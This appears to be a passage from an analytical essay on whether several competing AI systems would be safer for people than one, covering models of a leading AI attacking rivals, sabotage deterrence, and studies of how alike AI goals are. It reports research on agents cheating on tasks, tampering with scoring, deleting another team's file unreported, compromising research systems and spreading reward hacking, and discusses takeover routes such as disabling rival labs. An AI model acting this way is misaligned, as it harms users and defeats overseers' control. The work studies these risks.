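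Hanson's retirees are less exposed to this problem because they live off what they own. In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) expected that robots or their owners would eventually receive almost all the money paid for work. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson suggested that modest savings and secure property rights could keep many descendants alive. But the poorer half of the population owns only about 2 per cent of the world's wealth. Secure property rights would do little for them unless governments first gave them property, and governments would need to keep enough influence to do that.

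### Rules that leave people out

The most serious objection is that AIs could keep excellent rules among themselves but exclude people from their protection. Human societies have often done this. In the 1820s the Cherokee, a Native American nation in the south-eastern United States, adopted a written constitution and published a newspaper. They farmed, and they traded with their white neighbours. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia's laws had no force in their territory. Georgia gave away their land by lottery anyway, and in 1838 soldiers forced most of those who remained to march west. Thousands died. White Georgians had little reason to fear the same treatment, because everyone knew which group was excluded.

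Robbing one group sometimes hurts others. Salib and Goldstein mention the Portuguese Inquisition, which seized the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. Foreign lenders couldn't recover what those merchants owed them and became reluctant to do business with the Portuguese. Hanson expects this kind of wider harm to deter robbery, yet the persecution went on for more than two centuries.

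*Might law save us from uncaring AI* argues that such exclusion is easy when there is an obvious line between the groups, because AIs can then rob people without suggesting that anyone else will be next. The post therefore warns against giving humans and AIs different laws or separate legal systems. Salib and Goldstein's plan draws such a line, since it would deny AIs the rights to privacy, reproduction and unsupervised self-improvement. They worry that an AI that could copy or improve itself freely might soon have no reason to keep the peace. Both concerns are reasonable, and it is hard to see how one legal system could satisfy both.

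AIs might also end up with a separate legal system from people without anyone intending it. If they settled their disputes in milliseconds, by inspecting each other's code, people could not take part.

The number and variety of the systems still matter here. If three AIs held as much power as everyone else combined, they could agree on an exception for humans much more easily than a million AIs could. The post also suggests that a wide range of AIs, including some partly merged with people, would make it harder to say where humans ended and AIs began.

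## Whether several systems would stay close in power

AIs can enforce rules on each other only while none of them can overpower the rest. If one of twelve systems could defeat the other eleven together, it could break any treaty with them, and they could no longer protect people even if they wanted to. Much of the dispute over whether many AIs would be safer than a few is therefore about how large the leader's advantage would become. Someone who expects the leader to pull far ahead will expect one system to end up in control even if a dozen developers are competing, while someone who expects the systems to stay close in power can take checks and balances much more seriously.

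Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to let one agent take control of the world against all opposition. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines the term more strictly, requiring the leader to have an effective answer to every move its opponents could make. Being more intelligent than everyone else would not be enough, since, as Wu pointed out, systems only slightly less intelligent than the first superintelligence might be able to resist it. But Wu also thought that human conquerors are slowed by having to worry about their generals' loyalty, and that an AI would avoid this problem because its parts share its interests.

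Past wars are a mixed guide to whether a stronger system could defeat its rivals. The United States had far better technology than North Vietnam and still failed to win, partly because it was fighting a limited war against an enemy willing to bear much greater losses. A superintelligence that meant to remove all its rivals would not limit itself in this way, so the Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru may be closer precedents. Small Spanish forces, helped by local allies and European diseases, brought down two empires within a few years.

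### A race between attack and defence

In a 2023 draft, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treat this as a question of timing. They assume that the first powerful AI wants to disable any rival that might interfere with its plans, and that a second AI expects this and tries to protect itself. In the simplest version, there are only these two AIs, each acts as soon as it can, and an attack succeeds if and only if the target hasn't finished its defence.

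The model uses four lengths of time. *Take-off time*, T, runs from when an AI comes into existence until it is acting freely and can plan an attack or a defence. The *lag*, L, is the time between the start of the first AI's take-off and the start of the second's. *Attack time*, A, is how long it takes to plan and carry out an attack, and *defence time*, D, is how long it takes to plan and carry out a defence.

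Suppose a clock starts when the first AI begins its take-off. That AI can attack at time T + A. The second AI begins its take-off at L, finishes at L + T, and has its defence ready at L + T + D. So the first AI wins outright if T + A is less than L + T + D. Take-off time appears on both sides and drops out, which leaves

A < L + D.

This inequality favours the leader, because the rival survives only if an attack takes longer than the lag and the defence combined. The leader wins if an attack takes less time than the lag, since its rival will still be in take-off when the attack comes. It also wins if an attack takes less time than a defence, even if the two AIs start almost together.

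Nobody knows how long any of this would take, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein treated the three times as random quantities that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Their two examples are easiest to read in days. The figures in brackets are standard deviations.

| Lag | Attack time | Defence time | Leader's average margin | Chance that the leader wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (3) | 6 (1) | 3 (1) | 57 | almost 100% |
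| 15 (3) | 30 (3) | 3 (1) | −12 | 0.3% |

The leader wins if its margin, L + D − A, is above zero. In the first example, the margin averages 60 + 3 − 6 = 57 days. If the three times are independent, its standard deviation is √(9 + 1 + 1), or about 3.3 days. The average is 17 standard deviations above zero, so the leader is practically certain to win. In the second example, the margin averages 15 + 3 − 30 = −12 days, with a standard deviation of √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4 days. The leader wins only if the margin is more than 2.75 standard deviations above its average, which happens about 0.3 per cent of the time.

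Both results are extreme partly because the standard deviations are small. If the attack time in the second example had a standard deviation of 15 days instead of three, the leader's chance would rise to 22 per cent. With the original standard deviations, a longer lag would raise it to 50 per cent at 27 days and about 75 per cent at 30 days.

The model's most surprising result is that take-off time drops out, and I would be wary of that result if the two AIs differed much in strength.

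Bostrom argued that the shape of a take-off matters. If progress from human level to strong superintelligence takes a year, with nine slow months followed by three fast ones, a project six months ahead reaches strong superintelligence three months before its rival enters the fast stage. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that, in their model, a finished defence holds however capable the attacker is. They accept that the shape of the take-off would matter if the chance of winning depended on relative capability. That chance very probably does depend on relative capability, since a defence built by a roughly human-level system might not last long against a strong superintelligence.

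The cancellation also requires both AIs to have the same take-off time. If the second AI's take-off were 20 days shorter than the first's, a 15-day lag would become a five-day lead. Each extra day that developers spent on alignment would have the same effect as another day of lag.

The model seems to have remained a draft. The Center for AI Safety's profile page for Simon Goldstein lists it as *The Polarity Problem* without naming a journal, although the page names one for another paper by the same pair.

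### How hard it is to defend

Whether a defence takes longer than an attack depends on the offence-defence balance. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect AIs to fight largely through cyberattacks. They cite research suggesting that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little, but may lose it as both invest more.

When both sides search harder for security holes in software, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later. Suppose a program has 100 holes, each side independently finds any given hole with the same probability, and the defender repairs every hole it finds. If each side finds 1 per cent of the holes, the attacker will have, on average, about one that the defender has missed. If each finds half, the attacker will have 25. At 90 per cent the number falls to nine, and at 99.9 per cent to about 0.1. Superintelligences might search thoroughly enough to give the defender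 the advantage, though every new piece of software would bring new holes.

Human engineers can start on this work before any superintelligence exists. The more holes they repair now, the less time later systems will need for defence. Limiting the AIs' computing power might also help. In one of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's examples, the leader's attack takes 100 days, the rival's defence takes 50 and the rival is 51 days behind, so the leader wins by one day. If less computing power makes both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack takes 150 days and the rival is ready after 126.

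How long an attack takes also depends on the method. An AI that broke into a rival laboratory's computers could delete the laboratory's models within hours, or introduce small errors into their training that nobody noticed for months. An engineered disease might take weeks or months to prepare. Winning elections or buying up the world's chips would probably take years, so only a system with a very long lead could rely on these methods.

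Defences that stop a misaligned system from disabling its rivals also stop an aligned system from disabling misaligned ones. Better security is therefore good for people if the most powerful system is probably misaligned, but its benefit is much less clear if that system is probably aligned.

### Whether the leader would attack

An AI that could attack might still prefer not to. In the next version of Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, each AI weighs the possible outcomes. Let W, F and N be the values the leader places on winning, on a failed attack and on not attacking. If the leader's chance of winning is p, it attacks when pW + (1 − p)F > N, or equivalently when p > (N − F)/(W − F).

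If the leading system values winning at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60 and a failed attack at 20, it will attack when its chance of winning is above 50 per cent. If retaliation or lost trade reduced the value of a failed attack to zero, the leader would need a chance above 60 per cent. But if a failed attack were still worth 55, a chance of just over 11 per cent would be enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore expect the leader to attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. They also suggest building AIs that value having everything only slightly more than having a large share. If total victory were worth only 70 in the first example, the leader would need a chance above 80 per cent.

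Allowing the follower to attack as well changes little by itself, because the follower starts late and the leader has had longer to prepare. The follower can win only if A + L is less than D. In the second numerical example, its lag and attack would take 45 days in total, while the leader's defence would take three.

Uncertainty about who is ahead matters more. If an attack takes 30 days, a defence takes ten and one AI is 60 days behind the other, a leader that knows it is ahead is sure to win. If neither AI knows which is ahead, each has at most a 50 per cent chance of winning, and will not attack if it requires a 60 per cent chance. Each also has a strong reason to defend itself, since it might be behind. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore suggest limiting what AIs know about their rivals' progress. But Fearon found that secrecy about strength can cause wars, and limiting this knowledge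 would also make it harder for AIs to verify each other's promises.

With more than two AIs, the leader has to defeat every rival to rule alone. If it has a 90 per cent chance against each of 11 rivals, and the chances are independent, its chance of defeating them all is 31 per cent. Dividing its resources among 11 targets would also slow each attack. But if all the rivals used the same software, one security flaw might expose them all, and the leader's chance of defeating them all would be about 90 per cent.

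The lag between first and second place also tends to be shorter when there are more builders. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein still don't recommend adding builders, because that would make it harder for humanity to decide against building such systems, or to find and disable dangerous ones. Their model covers fights between AIs, so it doesn't directly show whether people would survive. They expect a fight between AIs and people to look more like a conventional war.

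### What a head start is worth

The model measures a lead in time, but how much a lead matters depends on the speed of progress. If capability doubles every d months, a leader L months ahead of its nearest rival is 2^(L/d) times as capable.

| Capability doubles every | Lag of 1 month | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 times | 1.2 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 2 times | 16 times |
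| 2 weeks | 4.5 times | 90 times | 67 million times |

If capability doubles every three months, a company with a three-month lead has systems twice as capable as its rival's. If it doubles every two weeks, the same lead amounts to six and a half doublings, or a factor of about 90. Two companies that would be close rivals at the slower rate could therefore be far too unequal to compete at the faster one. Capability has no natural unit, so these factors are only a rough guide to who would win a fight.

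Rivals could also combine against a leader. In strategy games, an early leader grows faster because it is larger, and would usually win if the other players didn't gang up on it. To outweigh 11 equal rivals combined, a leader needs to be more than 11 times as capable as each of them. A three-month lead would be that large only if capability doubled in less than about 26 days. A coalition would still have to notice the threat and agree on a response before the leader grew further.

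Self-improvement can widen, preserve or narrow a lead. Suppose an AI's speed of improvement is proportional to its capability raised to some power, k. If k is 1, capability doubles at regular intervals and the ratio between leader and follower stays the same. If k is 2, capability in this model becomes infinite at a definite date. A leader three months ahead is twice as capable as its rival three months before that date, 14 times as capable a week before, and 92 times as capable a day before. If k is a half, the ratio shrinks over time. With the same three-month lag, the leader is 1.8 times as capable after one year and 1.1 times as capable after five.

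Nobody knows what k would be. Returns may diminish with current methods, because each equal improvement in a model's predictions takes a larger increase in computing power and data than the last. That might change if AIs discovered better methods.

Physical limits can also slow a leader down. Training a leading model commonly takes three to six months, so if every improvement needs a new training run, a three-month lead amounts to at most about one model generation. Chip factories and power stations take years to build. Doubling every two weeks would require improvements that don't have to wait for training runs or construction, such as better software around an existing model or a model that keeps learning as it works.

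Followers can also catch up by copying the leader. Companies learn from each other's publications, products and former employees. A rival that steals the leader's model closes the gap in a day if it has enough computers to run it. If such a theft succeeded every six months, no lead could last much longer than that. Good security therefore helps a leader stay ahead, though it also protects followers from attack.

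Specialisation might let several systems survive even if one were better overall. One could be best at designing chips and another at medicine, and each would gain by trading with the other. Human economies are full of specialists partly because nobody has time to learn everything and because very large organisations are hard to run. Both reasons are weaker for an AI, which can run copies of itself in every field and pass information between them far faster than people can talk. Specialisation would limit such an AI's power mainly where specialised systems owned something it couldn't easily reproduce, such as rare data or factories.

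### How far apart the builders are

So far no AI developer has kept a long lead. The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one index of capability. After the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score on this index rose by about 14 points per year. OpenAI's o1 scored 142.7 that December. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 in March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 sixteen days later. The gap between the last two scores equals about two months of progress at that rate, and their margins of error overlap.

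Those scores are old for this field, but three American companies still share the lead in December 2026, and the best downloadable models, which are Chinese, remain some months behind. Chinese laboratories are short of computing power, which limits how quickly they can match the largest American training runs. Computing power is also uneven among the American companies. By one estimate, Google has about 25 per cent of AI computing power, Meta and OpenAI 11 per cent each, and Anthropic 6 per cent. If AIs took over research and their output depended mainly on the number of chips, that inequality would matter much more than it does now.

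Public comparisons also leave out unreleased models. As The Rundown AI points out, a laboratory can use a frontier model internally before anyone else has it. In August 2026 OpenAI was running its Astra model in high-security research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Two companies that released equally good models on the same day could still be months apart in the models they use internally.

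If today's gaps of two or three months persisted until the first superintelligence, the leader's head start would be much longer than a cyberattack that takes days. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's simple model, the leader would then win. That conclusion is probably too strong, because the model assumes that a follower can't begin its defence until it has completed its own take-off, while real companies would have human engineers and slightly weaker AIs defending them all along.

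### How much AI speeds up AI research

A lead would matter much more if AIs did most of the work of improving AI. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, reported that more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, warned in a September paper that automating AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. If three years of progress took three months, a three-month lead would represent as much progress as a three-year lead does today.

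Laboratories have begun to measure how far AI can automate research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged the results. More than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention.

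In November, OpenAI published a second report under the same main title. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success varied widely by type of task, at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

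Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes. OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' judgement. They said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. If that continues, agents may already be starting to do the part of research that is hardest to automate.

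The slowest steps in AI research limit its overall speed. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To go from a doubling every three months to one every two weeks, research would have to go about 6.5 times as fast, so AI would have to take over roughly 85 per cent of the work on the same assumption. The research would also need enough computing power for its experiments.

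AI can also speed up the remaining work, so the real effect may be larger. METR, an independent evaluator, found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the change, though this was not a controlled experiment. At that rate, a three-month lead contains as much progress as a lead of almost six months used to.

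Forecasts based on benchmarks alone may exaggerate how soon leads will become decisive, because real research is messier than benchmark tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the length of tasks that AIs complete inside OpenAI and Google with projections from a popular benchmark. At an 80 per cent success rate, the projected lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's.

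On the other side, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the total cognitive labour of AI models is growing more than twentyfold each year, and forecasts a century of technological progress within a decade. With that much extra labour, progress could be fast even if returns diminish strongly. Present evidence fits a doubling of the speed of research much better than a sixfold increase, but the speed-up is growing.

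Faster progress would also put a developer further behind its rivals whenever it paused out of caution. After its agents compromised its research systems in July, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. A leader that pauses for two weeks loses about a tenth of its capability relative to rivals who carry on if capability doubles every three months, and half if it doubles every two weeks.

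### Threatening to sabotage the leader

States might use force to stop each other from pulling ahead. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by hacking and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. No state would try, because each would expect this response. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted states to agree in advance on the steps of escalation and to build data centres far from cities.

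Sabotage works by shortening the leader's lead. If an attack on the leader's data centres set it back two months, a three-month lead would shrink to one month. With a doubling every two weeks, that would reduce its advantage from a factor of 90 to about 4.5.

Analysts at the think tank RAND and at MIRI were among the plan's early critics. A basic difficulty is knowing when to act. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but a decisive advance in AI might be a few pages of code running in a data centre that also serves ordinary customers. A state that waited for proof might act too late, but acting on every suspicion would mean attacking its rivals constantly. If the leader's capability doubled every two weeks, it would more than quadruple during a month of hesitation.

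Sabotage might also fail, because a company can keep copies of its models in several places and spread training across many sites. If rivals have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a bid for dominance and a 50 per cent chance of stopping a bid they detect, the bid succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A state that valued success at 100, staying level at 60 and a failed bid at 20 would go ahead, since it needs only a 50 per cent chance of success. Bombing a nuclear power's data centres could also start a far worse war than the one it was meant to prevent. And the threat of sabotage does not keep several companies in one country close in power unless their own government is willing to restrain the leader.

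States might instead stop racing out of self-interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states choosing whether to race for superintelligence, and assumes a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Whether pausing is rational depends on how bad the catastrophe would be and on the capability gap between the states. In one of the paper's four "strategic worlds", both states prefer to pause.

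In a simplified example, two states are racing, and the race has a 15 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. Without a catastrophe, winning is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing, while a joint pause is worth 40 to each state. Two equal rivals each expect 42.5 from racing, before counting the harm from a catastrophe, so both prefer a pause if that harm is above about 17. A leader with a 90 per cent chance of winning expects 76.5, and prefers a pause only if the harm is above about 243. Near equality therefore makes it easier to agree to stop. If the states race anyway, near equality makes the race more dangerous, because in the model of Armstrong and colleagues a leader with a narrow lead takes fewer precautions.

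## Whether independently built systems would really have different goals

Twelve systems of equal strength would restrain each other only if they had different goals. The earlier calculations treated each system's goals as independent of the others'. But developers train their systems on much of the same text, use similar methods and copy each other's successes. If a shared method produces bad goals at one company, it may produce them at all the others.

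### One draw shared by many systems

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that with probability r all the systems share one draw, so that they are either all aligned or all misaligned. Otherwise, each system gets its own draw. If each of N systems has a probability p of being aligned, the chance that at least one is aligned is

rp + (1 − r)(1 − (1 − p)^N).

If 50 systems each have a 10 per cent chance of being aligned, and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one is aligned is 99.5 per cent. That chance falls to about 28 per cent if there is an 80 per cent probability (r = 0.8) that all 50 share a single outcome and a 20 per cent probability that their outcomes are independent. The shared case contributes 8 percentage points and the independent case about 20.

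| Number of systems | r = 0 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 12 | 72% | 41% | 22% | 10% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 55% | 28% | 10% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 55% | 28% | 10% |

Going from 50 systems to 1,000 makes almost no difference once r is 0.5 or more. Making the systems less alike helps much more. If r fell from 0.8 to 0.4, the chance with 50 systems would rise from 28 to 64 per cent.

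Similarity can also protect people. If one misaligned system could kill everyone, people are safe only if every system is aligned. For twelve independent systems that are each 90 per cent likely to be aligned, the chance of that is 28 per cent. It rises to 78 per cent when r is 0.8. Similarity therefore makes it less likely that a single bad system will appear among many good ones, though it also makes it less likely that people will find a few allies among many bad ones.

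Real systems would probably fall somewhere between perfect copies and fully independent systems. Suppose all developers use the same methods, which are equally likely to be fairly good, giving each system a 19 per cent chance of being aligned, or poor, giving each a 1 per cent chance. The average is still 10 per cent, and the correlation between any two systems is only 0.09, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match. Yet the chance that at least one of 50 systems is aligned falls to 70 per cent, because if the methods are poor, all 50 will often fail. Comparing systems in pairs could therefore make the shared risk look much smaller than it is.

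Systems that all fail to adopt the goals their developers intended could still have different goals from one another. One might pursue paperclips and another staples, in which case neither would be on people's side, but the two would still be rivals. They might then keep each other in check or make the kind of deal that Yudkowsky expects.

### What makes goals alike, and what makes them differ

Most language models start by learning to predict text from the internet, which may lead them to make similar judgments. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared how several models and expert human observers rated teaching from classroom transcripts. The models' ratings agreed with each other much more than with the experts', and the paper suggests that the shared text and training objective are the reason.

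Developers also train new models on the answers of older ones, which can pass on the older models' habits. Outsiders may not know when this has happened. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Neither company had publicly stated any direct relationship between the two models.

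Companies' published principles also overlap. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec set out how each company wants its models to behave. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) combined the two documents into one list of 16 values.

Several things make different goals more likely. Training involves chance, for instance in a model's starting numbers and the order of its data, and the same data can produce many different models that perform equally well. Developers also reward different behaviour. A company that rewards an agent whenever its code passes the tests may get an agent that tampers with the tests, while a company that also inspects the work may not. Owners have different purposes too, and a military laboratory would presumably want its system to behave differently from a firm's homework assistant.

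The goals of systems that keep learning could also diverge after release. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports 54 runs in which models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. Three values appeared in every model's instructions, and two others in only some. All the models behaved safely, but the Claude models wrote about safety as an operating rule, while the GPT models and Grok adopted it as a value. One Claude model, Sonnet, did not name safety as a value in any of its nine runs. That difference might matter far more in a system that could change its own rules than in a chatbot.

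Even one company's systems do not keep the same values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that more capable models have more concentrated and stable values than weaker ones, a pattern it calls "value crystallization". But successive releases in the same family still had different value profiles, so each round of training changed the values.

### How alike present models are

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested five American and five Chinese models, including versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi, on 15,000 multiple-choice questions. The questions were based on 3,000 real requests for advice posted on Reddit, on subjects such as careers, money and marriage. Each question offered four actions, and each action expressed a different one of ten basic human values, such as security, achievement or benevolence.

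Huang and colleagues then counted how often each model chose each value and compared the profiles. The correlation was between 0.99 and 1.00 for every pair of models, whichever country they came from. Among 47 people living in the United States, the correlations ranged from −0.79, which means nearly opposite priorities, to 0.98.

The models are probably less alike than these figures suggest. A profile contains only ten totals, so two models could choose security equally often but in quite different dilemmas. Each person answered about 107 questions, while most models answered 75,000, including repeats with different wording, so chance affected the human profiles much more. The average human profile also matched the average model profile at 0.99, so part of the agreement may come from the options, which two language models wrote. Some options may have been better advice than others. Still,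 chance is unlikely to explain why some people had nearly opposite priorities while no two models did.

Chiu and colleagues found more disagreement among models when they ran a test called LitmusValues on more than 20 of them. The test uses 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI has to choose between two actions, such as reporting that another AI has faked its results or hiding this to protect medical trials that are helping dying patients. Each choice counted as a win for the values behind it, and the researchers used these wins to rank 16 values for each model.

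Every company's leading model ranked privacy first or second, and creativity, adaptability and learning came near the bottom. The models disagreed about care, which came tenth for GPT-4.1 and eleventh for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but in the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3. In one dilemma, an AI that grades creative writing finds a hidden cry for help in a student's essay, although its instructions cover only technique. Gemini and DeepSeek reported it to a human, but GPT and Claude did not. Models that agree about most values can evidently act differently when two of those values conflict.

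Two further studies also found that models share priorities, but the priorities differed between the studies. In *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 models how similar each of 520 replies was to their own thoughts. They had already given the replies to 681 people and measured which values went with liking each one. The models generally put benevolence, security and self-direction first, and gave less weight to tradition, power and achievement. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) made three models choose between two options in 5,728 real dilemmas. All three favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. The results may differ because asking models what they think measures something different from making them choose.

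Studies of mistakes avoid some of these problems, because a wrong answer is easier to identify than a value. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared models on three sets of tasks, the largest covering 349 models. When two models were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer, and more accurate models made more similar errors.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) asked GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model to forecast the answers to 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By a standard formula, if n equally good forecasts have errors with a correlation of c, their average is as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent forecasts. The three models were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and a thousand equally similar models would be worth only 1.3. The study gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.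 At 0.2, three people are worth 2.1 independent forecasters and a thousand are worth almost five. The human range comes from earlier research, though, and the gap may be smaller on identical questions because some questions surprise everybody.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) provides weaker evidence. It found that GPT and Claude models tended to choose the same wrong answers with high confidence, but the result was based on only 12 such cases and was not statistically significant.

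Although a mistaken forecast is not a goal, a well-meaning system can still be wrong about what people want. Wu's argument that well-meaning systems would correct each other assumes that they make different mistakes. If they all misunderstood human welfare in the same way, none of them would notice the mistake.

### Very different rates of cheating

The AI security company Gray Swan has found much larger differences than these studies of values did. One of the tests in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, measures how often an agent cheats on ordinary tasks. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing a boundary to reach the goal. In one case, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared.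 It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
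| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the figures for Claude and Grok. The worst model cheated almost 80 times as often as the best. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Models from the same company can also differ greatly, as Google's three did.

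An earlier test by the British government's AI Security Institute found less variety. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, the institute ran each model 475 times on hacking exercises with set limits. Three OpenAI models broke the rules in 11 to 14 per cent of runs, and Anthropic's Claude 4.7 Opus did so in 9 per cent. CyberScoop reported that the models' capability did not predict how much they cheated, and that the researchers attributed the cheating to training and alignment techniques. If they are right, companies that train their models in similar ways can end up with the same failing, and can largely remove it by changing their training.

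Gray Swan's results are compatible with the near-identical profiles that Huang and colleagues found. Huang's team asked models to choose between pieces of advice when no choice could gain them anything, while Gray Swan's agents could finish a task more easily by cheating. Models may prefer the same advice and still act differently when cheating would help them, and how they act then is probably the better guide to what a powerful system would do.

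But different rates of cheating don't prove that the models have different goals. A model that cheats in 1 per cent of runs might pursue a high score as strongly as one that cheats in half of them, but cheat less because it predicts it will be caught or recognises the test. The rates also don't show whether the models cheat in the same scenarios. If the models that cheat least do so only where all the others cheat too, they will not catch the others in those cases, where it matters most.

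### Whether the differences survive contact

Systems that start out different may become more alike by working together. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, set up panels of AI agents to review computer code, job applications and scientific papers. Each agent had its own role, such as checking code for security or for readability. Over five rounds, the agents gave scores, saw the panel's feedback and scored again. In most settings, the variance of their scores, a measure of how far they disagreed, fell by about half or more.

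Agreement did not always make the panels more accurate. The code panels cut the total number of security flaws by up to half, but some kinds of flaw became more common over the rounds because the reviewers grew too confident to notice them. For two rounds of the hiring task, Ganesh and colleagues told one agent to favour certain ethnic groups. The other agents picked up the bias and kept it after the instruction ended. Building the panels from several companies' models did not solve these problems, since the models often missed the same things.

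Agents lose some of this variety even without contact with each other. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, gave 25 agents different characters and opinions and had them discuss subjects such as abortion and immigration for ten rounds. They also ran the same agents alone, with each rereading only its own earlier replies. The agents lost 44 per cent of their variance on average when alone, and about 80 per cent in groups. The groups ended up less varied than the same agents alone in 98 of 108 runs. In 53 runs, every agent that still held an opinion ended up on the same side, although the two sides had started equal.

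All 25 agents in each discussion were copies of one small model, and their opinions came from instructions. The experiment is therefore better evidence about copies assigned different opinions than about systems whose training gave them different goals. It suggests that a company could not create lasting diversity by telling many copies of one model to disagree.

Differences that come from training seem to last longer. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) built a simulated social network in which several companies' models played characters taken from a real network for AI agents. They rotated the models among the characters to separate the effects of model and character. With two models in the network, the choice of model explained 10.2 per cent of the variation in how many comments a post received. With four, it explained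 31.7 per cent, while the share explained by the character fell from 8.6 to 5.6 per cent. A classifier could also identify the model from an agent's wording 92 per cent of the time.

The particular models in each network may account for some of the rise from 10.2 to 31.7 per cent. One model attracted unusually many comments and another unusually few, and every four-model network contained both, while most two-model networks did not. The study measured popularity and style, and two systems could keep very different styles while pursuing the same goal.

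Agents that behave well alone can still pick up bad behaviour from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat, 94 per cent cheated too if it had been accepted, and 34 per cent did if an AI reviewer had rejected it. The habit carried over to new problems, where 70 per cent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

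In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the rest. If one of 50 agents cheated in view of all the others, and they copied it at the 44 per cent rate, about 22 of the other 49 would cheat too. So r does not depend only on how developers train their systems, because systems that start with independent faults could come to share them by reading each other's work. Rival companies' systems would not normally share a record of their work, but they might well read the same public code and accounts of what other agents had got away with.

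### Goals that tests may miss

Nobody has a reliable way to read a model's goals directly. A model's stated values are a poor guide even to its choices in tests. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.32 between the values in models' questionnaire answers and the values behind their choices. The correlation for people was only slightly higher, at 0.41. Chiu and colleagues found slightly negative correlations for the two models they checked, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Privacy ranked fourteenth in both models' stated values but first in their choices.

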